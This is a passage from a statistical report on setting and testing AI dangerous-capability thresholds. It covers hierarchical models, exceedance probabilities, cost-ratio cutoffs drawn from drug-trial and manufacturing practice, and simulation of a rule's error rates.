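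The evaluator can use the same draws for other definitions of θ. If θ is the chance of success within ten attempts, the evaluator computes 1 − (1 − p_i)^10 for each task in a draw and averages over tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives uncertainty estimates for several such measures, including the chance of at least one success and the chance of succeeding every time.

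The same method works for an uplift ratio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that gave novices five laboratory tasks, with help from either an AI system or the internet. The researchers compared statistical models that treated the tasks separately with models that partially pooled them. They chose a pooled model that also allowed for differences in participants' skill, because it predicted held-out data better, and used its simulated outcomes to compute the ratio of success rates between the two groups. The exceedance probability would be the fraction of simulated ratios above a stated τ.

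### Tested tasks and new tasks

An average success rate can refer to the tasks in the test or to all the tasks they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The two can have nearly the same estimate but very different uncertainty, because only the uncertainty in generalized accuracy accounts for which tasks happened to be chosen for the test.

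Exceedance probabilities can differ widely, as the results of Mustahsan and colleagues show. GPT-4o with web search answered 22.7% correctly on the easiest level of GAIA, over 53 questions with 64 attempts each. Mustahsan and colleagues set no threshold, so the table assumes that τ is 25%. It gives approximate exceedance probabilities calculated from their published variances with a flat prior.

| Treatment of the 3,392 attempts | Standard error | Exceedance probability |
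|---|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 0.7 points | About 0.001 |
| θ is the average over these 53 questions | 0.5 points | Below 0.0001 |
| θ is the average over new questions of the same kind | 4.4 points | About 0.30 |

The system is almost certainly below the threshold on these 53 questions, but there is a 30% chance that it is above the threshold on new questions of the same kind. Treating every attempt as independent slightly overstates the uncertainty about the tested questions and greatly understates the uncertainty about new ones.

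Capability thresholds usually concern new tasks, since an attacker's target is not in the test set. In that case, the evaluator should use generalized accuracy and count the choice of tasks as a source of error, though the result still applies only to tasks like those in the test.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and compared simpler averages with generalized linear mixed models, a class that includes the hierarchical model above. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler methods but narrower confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The narrower intervals rely on additional assumptions and are trustworthy only if those roughly hold. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy,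 so a gap on the test questions might not extend to similar questions.

The mixed models also separated the two sources of variance. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are valid. In the tables task, results varied less when the same question was repeated and more from one question to another, so an evaluator learns less from repeating its questions.

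### How hierarchical models have performed

HiBayES, the framework from Luettgau and colleagues, has its clearest advantage with clustered or unbalanced data. Their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the answers gives about 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because 84% of the questions are about it. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the scores for the two domains. Which figure is right depends on how much each domain should count, so using the hierarchical model is as much a choice about how to define θ as a statistical improvement.

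Luettgau and colleagues also argue that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly narrow compared with their model's intervals. In that example, their intervals are wider mostly because they cover 95% of the probability, while one standard error on each side covers about 68%. An ordinary 95% interval for 47% correct out of 1,257 runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as their 44% to 49%. The choice of method hardly matters with thousands of independent answers. In a second comparison, covering four benchmarks, their model and a conventional t-test agreed that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding questions, and on BoolQ, a reading test.

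The choice of statistical model matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The team collected 11,650 attempts at GAIA's 165 tasks, usually ten per task in each setting. They compared a binomial model with a beta-binomial one, which lets success rates vary more between tasks and so can describe a system that passes every attempt at some tasks and fails every attempt at others. The beta-binomial model was estimated to predict new data more accurately. The binomial model gave each task a single difficulty for all four AI models, so it could not describe a task that one of them always solved and another never solved.

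Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar result on a mathematics competition and a set of agent tasks. A beta-binomial model fitted markedly better, and standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, although the ranking of the agents barely changed. This error matters little for a leaderboard, which uses only the order, but it matters for an exceedance probability, which depends directly on the width of the posterior. The choice of model is not settled, and Pilditch preferred the log-odds model to a standard beta-binomial one because it was computationally more reliable in his simulations.

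The main alternative is the *cluster bootstrap*, which picks whole tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts at each, and recomputes the average thousands of times to see how much it varies. It needs no prior and few assumptions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, compares it with hierarchical Bayesian models, a bootstrap of single items, and ordinary confidence intervals. The comparison covers question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, with less data in the agent tests.

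Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they were not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This favours hierarchical models for small tests, though stability is weaker evidence than accuracy because a statistical model with a strong prior gives stable estimates even when they are wrong.

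The cluster bootstrap is especially unreliable when successes are rare, as they often are in tests of dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to 20 items to check an effect on how often AI models complied with harmful requests. The p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18, even though 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect. Harmful compliance hardly varied in a small share of resamples, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. If a system fails every task, every resample also has a success rate of zero, so the bootstrap wrongly shows no uncertainty. A Bayesian model still gives a range of plausible rates, but with so little data the upper end of that range depends heavily on the prior.

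### When pooling hides a dangerous domain

Partial pooling steadies estimates by moving extreme results towards the average. If an evaluator tests a system in ten domains with 20 attempts each, it may score high in one domain by luck, and pooling makes a false alarm less likely. But if the system really is much better in that domain than in the others, the same adjustment can cause the evaluator to miss a crossed threshold.

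In another constructed example, a system succeeds in 8 of 20 independent attempts at malware tasks, where the threshold is a 25% success rate. Its average success rate over all cyber domains is known to be 12%. The malware results alone give a 0.94 probability that its true success rate on malware tasks exceeds the threshold. The table shows the approximate probabilities after pooling those results with the average, under three assumptions about how much domains differ.

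| σ_domain | Range expected to hold about two thirds of domains | Estimated malware success rate | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | None | 40% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 5% to 27% | 34% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 8% to 18% | 24% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 11% to 13% | 13% | Below 0.001 |

The same 20 results can support opposite verdicts, depending on the value of σ_domain. The data can help to estimate it, but a test with three or four domains provides little information about how much domains differ in general, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior. In their comparison of coding with reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues gave σ_domain a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts about 95% of its probability below 0.2. They had enough data, thousands of answers, to outweigh this prior, but an evaluator who used the same prior with 20 attempts per domain could hide a real difference between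 domains.

AI capabilities are often uneven, so a prior under which domains are nearly alike needs a specific justification. Pilditch gives a related warning that broad groupings produce a precise estimate sooner but can hide differences within the group. An evaluator whose threshold concerns a single domain can report the exceedance probability both with and without pooling. If the two lead to different verdicts, the remedy is to run more tasks in that domain. With 80 successes in 200 independent attempts, the pooled probability in the example rises from 0.47 to above 0.99 when σ_domain is 0.5. If σ_domain is fixed at 0.1, the same results leave the probability below 0.001.

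## Choosing the cutoff from the costs of a miss and a false alarm

Under a uniform prior, 3 successes in 20 attempts give an exceedance probability of 0.19. That justifies safeguards if missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than imposing unnecessary safeguards, but not if the two mistakes are about equally bad. Decision theory turns this comparison into a value for the cutoff c. Statisticians have worked out cutoffs this way for medicine and manufacturing, but the method is still a proposal for AI capability thresholds.

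### From two costs to one cutoff

Let π be the exceedance probability, L_FA the cost of a false alarm and L_miss the cost of a miss. Both costs are relative to the correct verdict, which therefore costs nothing. An evaluator who declares the threshold crossed is wrong with probability 1 − π, at an average cost of (1 − π) × L_FA. One who doesn't declare it is wrong with probability π, at an average cost of π × L_miss. Declaring is cheaper when:

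(1 − π) × L_FA < π × L_miss

This rearranges to:

π > L_FA / (L_FA + L_miss)

The right-hand side is the cutoff c. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the evaluator doesn't need to express either cost in dollars or lives. If a miss is R times as costly as a false alarm, c is 1/(1 + R). The table applies this formula to the test with 20 attempts, a threshold of 25% and a uniform prior.

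| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cutoff c | Successes needed in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One nineteenth | 0.95 | 9 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 5 |
| 4 times | 0.20 | 4 |
| 9 times | 0.10 | 3 |
| 19 times | 0.05 | 2 |
| 99 times | 0.01 | 1 |

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the evaluator declares the threshold crossed at 3 successes, although the observed rate of 15% is well below the 25% line. The posterior probability that the threshold has been crossed is then 0.19. If a false alarm costs 1, declaring has an average cost of 0.81, and not declaring has an average cost of 9 × 0.19, or about 1.7.

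By the same formula, a cutoff of c is optimal only if a false alarm is c/(1 − c) times as bad as a miss. An evaluator who picks 0.95 because 95% confidence is customary is therefore acting as if needless safeguards were 19 times as bad as an unguarded dangerous system. Requiring the whole of a central 95% credible interval to lie above the threshold is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.975, which raises the ratio to 39. Such ratios are very hard to defend for a threshold meant to prevent mass casualties, though they might suit one for a minor nuisance whose safeguards would shut down a popular service.

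An evaluator can also account for the harm from a miss or a false alarm by moving τ. The FDA describes a simple version of this for drugs, in which the company sets the smallest worthwhile benefit high enough to outweigh the drug's risks. The equivalent for AI is to set τ below the level at which harm begins, as a safety margin. But an evaluator who uses both a margin and a low cutoff may be counting the same harm twice. If harm begins at 25%, lowering τ to 15% and setting c at 0.10 means that one success in 20 attempts is enough to declare the threshold crossed.

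### Error rates that depend on the disease

The usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug is the same for every disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the limit would be if regulators minimised the expected harm to patients. In their model, approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting an effective one leaves the disease untreated.

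They took the costs from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. For each disease, they added deaths to years lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation gave 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. They assumed that, before its trial, every drug had an even chance of working. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their costs.

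| Disease | Severity | Optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug | Cutoff on the probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 0.09 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 0.12 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 0.21 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.58 |

The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. For pancreatic cancer, 27.9% is how often an ineffective drug would be approved, and 0.09 is the cutoff, the lowest probability of working at which a drug would be approved. Lowering the cutoff raises the percentage of ineffective drugs approved.

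Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backward from the standard 2.5% limit and found that it would be optimal for a disease that affects roughly 15,000 to 25,000 people and has a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, which is milder than nearly all the 25 diseases they studied. So the limit may sound neutral, but it implies a particular judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, as does a 0.95 cutoff for an AI system. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the journal version of the paper, gives slightly different optimal rates of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

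Montazerhodjat and Lo call the process objective, which is only partly true. The health data are public and anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but someone had to decide how a year of disability compares with a death. Montazerhodjat and Lo also used the same figure for every drug's side effects, though a more toxic drug would need a higher cutoff.

They remark that medicine took its usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the cost-based cutoff for manufacturing. A buyer deciding whether to approve a factory process typically measures 20 to 50 parts and computes an index of how comfortably they fit the specification. If the buyer approves every process that scores above a fixed line, a process whose true index is exactly on the line has about an even chance of passing.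 Jiang and Yang propose approving a process only if the probability that it falls short is at most 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the cost of approving a bad process divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. The same formula applies to an AI evaluator, for whom approving a process corresponds to clearing a system.

They suggest a λ of 20 or more for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, 5 to 10 for mass consumer products, and close to 1 for cosmetic features. These values are rough guides not based on data, but they put the cutoff for safety-critical parts below 0.05. The simulations support their rule less strongly than they first appear to, because the largest savings, over 90% of expected losses, are for a process exactly on the line. The calculation treats approving that process as a mistake, although it is good enough by the paper's own definition. For processes just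 above the line, their rule can do slightly worse than the simple comparison because it rejects more good ones.

Even in medicine, few trials use explicit costs. *Clinical trial design as a decision problem* (2017) discusses why, and describes a trial that used a formal cost calculation only for the final decision. For stopping early, the designers used reasonable but ad hoc limits.

### Holding the model for another test

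So far the evaluator has had two options, but a developer can often delay a release while somebody runs a better test. Suppose that holding the model costs a fixed amount h and that the further test settles whether θ is above τ. Holding is then the cheapest option when h is less than both π × L_miss and (1 − π) × L_FA, which means:

h / L_miss < π < 1 − h / L_FA

With L_FA = 1, L_miss = 9 and h = 0.3, the evaluator should hold the model when π is between 0.033 and 0.70.

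| Successes in 20 attempts | Exceedance probability | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Up to 0.02 | Clear the model |
| 2 to 5 | 0.07 to 0.57 | Hold it for the further test |
| 6 or more | 0.74 and above | Declare the threshold crossed |

Without the option to hold, the evaluator would have cleared the model at 2 successes and declared the threshold crossed at 3, 4 or 5. Holding therefore prevents some misses and some false alarms. It stops being worthwhile once h reaches 0.9, because either clearing the model or declaring the threshold crossed then always has an expected loss at least as low.

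The two limits give a cost-based reason for using a low cutoff for temporary measures and a higher one for the formal label, as OpenAI appeared to do with Astra.

Few tests of dangerous capabilities are conclusive. Suppose the further test misses one in ten of the systems that are above τ but never raises a false alarm. The expected cost of holding is then 0.3 plus a tenth of the expected cost of a miss, or 0.3 + 0.9π. Holding has the lowest expected cost only when π is between about 0.04 and 0.37. With 5 successes, π is above this range, so the evaluator should now declare the threshold crossed straight away rather than delay safeguards for an imperfect test.

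The value of h isn't really fixed either, because it rises with the length of the test. Montazerhodjat and Lo include this in their model, where every extra patient in a trial delays an effective drug for everyone waiting for it. Their optimal trial is smaller for pancreatic cancer (1,027 patients in each group) than for prostate cancer (2,414), largely because delay does more harm when the disease is more severe. For an AI model, h would include the benefits that users lose while they wait and any harm the model could do in the meantime, which may be considerable if staff keep using it internally.

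### When harm grows with the distance above the threshold

The formula assigns the same cost to every miss, but missing a system that succeeds at 90% of attacks is probably much worse than missing one that succeeds at 26%. If the cost of a miss depends on how far θ is above τ, two systems with almost the same exceedance probability can warrant different verdicts, so no fixed cutoff on π is optimal.

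Suppose a false alarm costs 1, and a miss costs 1 for each percentage point by which the true success rate θ exceeds the threshold τ = 25%. One system succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts and another in 44 of 200. We use a uniform prior on θ for both.

| | 3 of 20 | 44 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Average excess over τ, if θ is above it | 5.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Expected cost of not declaring | 1.1 | 0.3 |
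| Expected cost of declaring | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cheaper verdict | Declare | Don't declare |

The expected cost of not declaring a crossing is the probability that the system is above the threshold times the average excess if it is. The second system was measured more precisely, with 200 attempts, so if it is above the threshold, it is probably only just above it, and a miss would do little harm. The first system's short test leaves open the possibility that it is much more capable. With a fixed cutoff of 0.10, the evaluator would have declared the threshold crossed for both systems. Under these costs, declaring a crossing for the second system has the lower expected cost only once the probability that it is above the threshold reaches about one third.

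When harm rises steadily with θ, a single cutoff is likely to be too strict for long tests or too lax for short ones. The evaluator can avoid this by using the posterior draws to compute the expected cost of each verdict. For the verdict that clears the system, this means working out the cost of clearing it at each drawn value of θ and averaging the results. A fixed cutoff is easier to explain and commit to publicly, and it is a fair approximation when harm jumps at τ, for instance because an attack needs a minimum success rate to be worth attempting.

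For decades, cancer researchers have used a rule with costs proportional to distance. They use the first trials of a cancer drug to find the *maximum tolerated dose*, at which a chosen share of patients, often a third, suffer unacceptable side effects. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a method called escalation with overdose control. After each result, researchers recalculate the posterior for the maximum tolerated dose and give the next patient the dose that has a fixed probability α of being too high.

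Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, explain that α expresses a cost ratio, with an overdose counting as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. They run the original method with α at 0.25, which makes an overdose three times as bad. This matches the formula for c, which gives 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The two match because a dose can be adjusted in small steps. Each step up adds three units of cost if the patient is already past the limit and saves one if not, so it is worth taking until the chance of being past the limit reaches 25%. An AI evaluator can't adjust θ this way and has to choose between whole verdicts, which is why proportional costs give a fixed cutoff in dose-finding but not in capability testing.

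Some cancer trials start with a strict limit and relax it to 0.50 as results come in. Wheeler and colleagues point out that if the limit rises on a schedule, the method can recommend a higher dose immediately after a patient has a severe reaction. In their version, the limit rises only when patients tolerate their doses. They simulated 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten patterns of toxicity, and in most patterns their version chose the final dose better than the original method. An AI developer that plans to relax its cutoff as evidence accumulates could likewise do so only after reassuring results.

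A trial that combined two cancer drugs used a rule even closer to the one for capability thresholds. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* explains that doctors could move to a stronger regimen only if the posterior probability that the toxicity rate exceeded 35% was below a cutoff. The trial's designers chose that cutoff by simulation, without assigning a cost to either mistake.

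Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) report in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* that in June 2012 the FDA rejected a proposal to use overdose control and imposed a simpler step-by-step design, even though many FDA-approved trials had already used the method. Rogatko helped invent overdose control, so this is one side's account.

### Where the costs could come from

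A little more detail shows what an AI evaluator would have to estimate. Let S be the cost of the safeguards, H the harm that an unguarded system above τ would do, and e the fraction of that harm the safeguards would prevent. A false alarm wastes S. A miss allows harm of eH that the safeguards would have prevented, but saves their cost, so L_miss is eH − S. The cutoff is then:

c = S / (eH)

If S is 1, H is 20 and the safeguards would prevent half the harm, the cutoff c is 0.10. If they would prevent only a tenth of the harm, c rises to 0.50 because imposing them does less good. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore use this formula to justify a high cutoff, when it should instead improve the safeguards or hold the model back.

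Quantitative risk models are the most obvious source for H. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach developed at the research organisation SaferAI. An analyst breaks a threat into scenarios. For each scenario, experts estimate a range for the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They do this first for a world with little or no AI, and then for systems with given benchmark scores. A simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of annual damage. To estimate H, the evaluator would multiply the extra annual damage from a system above τ by the number of years before anyone would notice the miss.

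SaferAI and its collaborators have tried this on nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine. For one scenario, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, had them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts differed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities of success. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder.

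That makes it harder to set a cutoff, because the cost of a miss depends heavily on those quantities and matters most for highly capable systems. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts tended to predict less damage than the human experts and were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Their results can still help distinguish a ratio near 5 from one near 500, if the experts' ranges are narrow enough.

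The fraction e may be harder to estimate than H. The same report criticises developers' frameworks on the grounds that nobody can know how much safeguards reduce a risk that hasn't been measured. The cost of safeguards, S, should be the easiest of the three to estimate, since it consists mostly of engineering work, lost sales, delay and legitimate requests that the system wrongly refuses. But the developer holds most of the relevant information and has a reason to exaggerate S.

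When a cost is uncertain, the formula should use its average, which can be far from the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a miss is twice as costly as a false alarm, and a 10% chance that it is 100 times as costly. The average ratio is 11.8, which gives a cutoff of about 0.08. The most likely ratio, 2, would give 0.33. For catastrophes, a small chance of enormous damage can account for most of the average, but the median of an expert panel's estimates would not reflect it.

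The cutoff also depends on whose costs go into the formula. A developer bears the cost of most false alarms, through delayed products and lost customers, while the victims of a miss are mostly strangers. If a miss is nine times as costly to society as a false alarm, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, the developer's ratio is 0.9 and its preferred cutoff is 0.53 instead of 0.10. A company can arrive at the higher cutoff in good faith if it considers only its own costs. Montazerhodjat and Lo describe a similar split in medicine, although there the company can be the more cautious party, since people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about dangerous side effects than a company that could face lawsuits over them. An AI developer could publish its estimate of S, but someone responsible for the public should have a say in the ratio.

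### Working with a disputed ratio

People who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still agree on the verdict. Suppose some advisers think a miss is 4 times as bad and others think it is 99 times as bad, which gives cutoffs of 0.20 and 0.01. After 20 attempts, they would all clear a system with no successes and all declare the threshold crossed at 4 or more, so they would disagree only about 1, 2 or 3 successes, or 5% to 15% of attempts. After 200 attempts, they would disagree only about 36 to 44 successes, or 18% to 22% of attempts. More testing can therefore settle some disputes that seem to be about values.

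For results in the disputed zone, the evaluator can publish the break-even ratio, (1 − π)/π, at which the two verdicts have the same expected cost. The ratio is about 4.2 for 3 successes in 20, 12 for 2 successes, and 52 for 1. With 3 successes, readers should want the safeguards if they believe a miss is more than 4.2 times as costly as a false alarm, and not if they put the ratio lower. Readers can apply their own view of the costs without redoing the statistics, but the developer still has to commit to one ratio before the test.

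A roughly correct cost ratio is usually good enough. If a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm and the evaluator uses a ratio of 4, the verdict is wrong only when π is between 0.10 and 0.20, and the extra expected cost is at most the cost of one false alarm. An evaluator who uses a cutoff of 0.95 out of habit can lose up to 8.5 times that amount on a single verdict. Settling whether a miss is 9 or 15 times as costly as a false alarm matters much less than correctly identifying which of the two is more costly.

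### The case against very low cutoffs

If a miss could be catastrophic, the formula can push the cutoff close to zero. With a ratio of 999, c is 0.001, and a system that fails all 20 of 20 attempts still isn't cleared under a uniform prior, because the exceedance probability is 0.002. Even at a cutoff of 0.01, a test with 15 or fewer attempts can't clear any system. The safeguards would then apply permanently, whatever the results, and a developer might reasonably ask why it should pay for the test.

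Low cutoffs also produce many false alarms. Among systems with an exceedance probability of exactly 0.10, nine out of ten are below the threshold. Employees and regulators who keep seeing declarations about models that turn out to be harmless may stop taking the declarations seriously, and ignored declarations prevent no harm. Safeguards that are always on can also burden legitimate users, including defenders who need capable AI systems to find security flaws before attackers do.

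Developers already make some of these decisions without clear evidence of a crossing. Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although it was not sure that the model had reached the threshold. The LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this case and Anthropic's expectation that developers may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". With a low cutoff, developers would declare the threshold crossed in most of these ambiguous cases.

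Most of these objections are claims about the cost of a false alarm, so they belong in L_FA. If alarm fatigue and the burden on users triple that cost, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm falls from 9 to 3, and the cutoff rises from 0.10 to 0.25. A cutoff of 0.95 would require a much larger correction. The size of the fatigue effect needs to be measured, since the comparison with smoke detectors doesn't show how large it is.

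If no possible result could clear a system, either the test is too short for the standard or the prior already puts too much probability above τ. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, 10 failures in 10 attempts give an exceedance probability of 0.004, which clears the system at a cutoff of 0.01. With a uniform prior, the same result gives 0.04, which is too high. An evaluator can check for this before testing, and should either run more attempts or admit that the policy is to apply safeguards to every system.

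The cutoff also affects how much a developer wants to test. At 0.95, a developer has a reason to keep the test short, because 80 successes in 200 attempts lead to a declaration but 8 in 20 don't. At 0.05, the developer of a harmless model gains from testing it more, since only enough poor results will clear it. That incentive disappears if the cutoff is so low that no affordable test could clear a model. In that case, the low cutoff could trigger only a hold on the model or light monitoring, with expensive safeguards reserved for a higher cutoff. This would preserve the incentive to test without treating every doubtful result as a crossing.

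## Simulating the rule's error rates before adopting it

A cutoff based on the consequences of each kind of error determines how an evaluator should act on a given set of results. How often a planned test will end in the wrong verdict also depends on the number of attempts, the prior and how much tasks differ. The evaluator can estimate this error rate in advance by applying the rule to thousands of simulated systems whose true capability is known. Drug companies do this routinely when they plan Bayesian trials.

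Simulation can reveal flaws in a plausible rule. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for comparing language models, includes a rule that separates real differences from noise by comparing them with the range of scores in repeated runs. The rule came from experience of failures rather than theory. In simulation, it became less sensitive as the number of repeats grew, because the range of a sample widens with its size. With three repeats, the rule had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.65 standard deviations. With ten repeats, the difference had to be 7.17 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. Over the same increase in repeats, the difference that the Welch test, a standard statistical test, could detect with an 80% chance fell from 3.51 to 1.32 standard deviations.

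### The procedure

For a capability threshold, the simulation has seven steps.

1. Fix the rule: the definition of θ, the threshold τ, the analysis prior, the statistical model, the number of tasks and attempts, and the cutoff c.
2. Choose true values of θ. These should include τ itself, values on either side of it, a clearly harmless value and a clearly dangerous one.
3. Choose values for the nuisance parameters, the unknowns that affect the results but are not what the evaluator wants to measure. Variation in difficulty between tasks is the main example.
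4. For each combination of these values, generate many complete sets of test results, say 10,000.
5. Compute the exceedance probability for each data set as if θ were unknown, and record it with the verdict.
6. Tabulate how often the rule declares the threshold crossed. Where θ is at or below τ, that share is the false-alarm rate. Where θ is above τ, the remaining share is the miss rate.
7. If the error rates are too high, change the number of attempts, the prior or c, and repeat from step 4.

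*Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) describes the same loop for drug trials. The company starts with the smallest trial it is considering and increases the size until the design meets the limits on both kinds of error. If no affordable size works, the company has to change the cutoff, the prior or the limits.

Recording the exceedance probabilities in step 5 lets the evaluator try a different cutoff without generating new data. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this shortcut to compare 438 versions of a trial of a septic shock treatment in about eight minutes. The comparison was also fast because there was a formula for each posterior. The hierarchical models that suit AI tests usually lack one, so a program has to refit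 the model to every simulated data set, which can take a long time for 10,000 data sets.

### How many runs are enough

A simulated error rate is itself an estimate. If the true rate is p and the evaluator simulates R data sets, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/R)

If the true error rate is 5%, the simulated rate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 4.6% and 5.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Lee reports that companies typically use 10,000 or 100,000 runs in submissions to regulators and give a confidence interval with the result.

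A simulation of 1,000 runs can be too small when a rule's false-positive rate is close to its limit. He et al. studied a design with a true false-positive rate of 2.28%, just under a limit of 2.5%. They repeated the whole simulation 100 times at each of several sizes. With 1,000 runs, 27 of the 100 simulations wrongly put the design over the limit. With 10,000 runs, 9 did, and with 100,000, none did. They also warn that picking the best of several thousand candidate designs favours those whose simulated results were good by chance, so they checked each selected design again with a separate simulation.

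More simulation runs make the estimate of the rule's error rate more precise but don't lower the error rate itself.

### Error rates in the running example

The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each of the 21 possible scores on the test with 20 independent attempts, so this test needs no simulation. The table shows how often someone applying the rule with a uniform prior would declare the 25% threshold crossed.

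| True success rate θ | c = 0.10 (3 or more successes) | c = 0.50 (5 or more) | c = 0.95 (9 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.3% | Below 0.1% |
| 10% | 32% | 4% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 79% | 37% | 1% |
| 25% (τ) | 91% | 59% | 4% |
| 30% | 96% | 76% | 11% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 95% | 40% |
| 50% | Above 99.9% | 99% | 75% |

Declarations in the first four rows are false alarms, and failures to declare in the last three are misses. With c at 0.10, the evaluator misses a system with a 40% success rate in 0.4% of tests, but raises a false alarm in nearly a third of tests on a system with a 10% success rate. With c at 0.95, false alarms are rare, but the evaluator misses the 40% system in 60% of tests and a system with a 50% success rate, twice the threshold, in a quarter of tests.

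A developer that adopted the 0.95 cutoff because it sounded rigorous might not have expected this. The cutoff c does not directly indicate how often the rule will miss a dangerous system.

### True values close to the threshold

No cutoff makes the rule reliable when θ is close to τ. A system with a true success rate of 25.1% produces almost the same results as one with a rate of exactly 25%, so the rule declares the threshold crossed about equally often for both. With c at 0.10, this happens in 91% of tests, giving a 91% false-alarm rate at 25% and a 9% miss rate at 25.1%. With c at 0.95, the two rates are 4% and 96%. They add up to about 100% for every cutoff, so changing c lowers one error rate only by raising the other.

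Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, examined the same problem in manufacturing. Measuring more parts narrows the band around the buyer's cutoff in which the approval decision is unstable, but a process exactly at the cutoff still has a roughly even chance of approval. The band's width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of parts measured, so halving it takes four times as many parts. In data on 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, Jiang and Yang found that capability values near the usual cutoff were common.

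The same arithmetic applies to capability tests. With the cutoff c at 0.50, 20 independent attempts can distinguish a success rate of 10% from 40%, with about a 5% chance of error at either rate. Distinguishing 20% from 30% with the same reliability takes about 200 attempts, and 24% from 26% takes about 5,000. An evaluator who can run only 20 attempts should therefore state in advance which true success rates the test can distinguish, and treat the verdict as unreliable for rates between them.

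Some safety arguments claim that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes that confidence in such an argument should fall as evaluation results approach the threshold. It doesn't say by how much, but an evaluator could use a table like the one above to estimate the drop.

### Calibrating the cutoff to an error rate

An evaluator can also use simulation for *error-rate calibration*, choosing c to keep an error rate below a limit. The evaluator specifies the true value of θ at which the limit applies, simulates the test at that value, and adjusts c until the error rate is low enough. Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian rule should have to meet such a limit.

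What matters most is which error the limit applies to. The table shows four calibrations of the 20-attempt test.

| Limit | Successes needed | Cutoff c | False alarms at θ = 10% | Misses at θ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at τ no higher than 2.5% | 10 | 0.98 to 0.99 | Below 0.1% | 76% |
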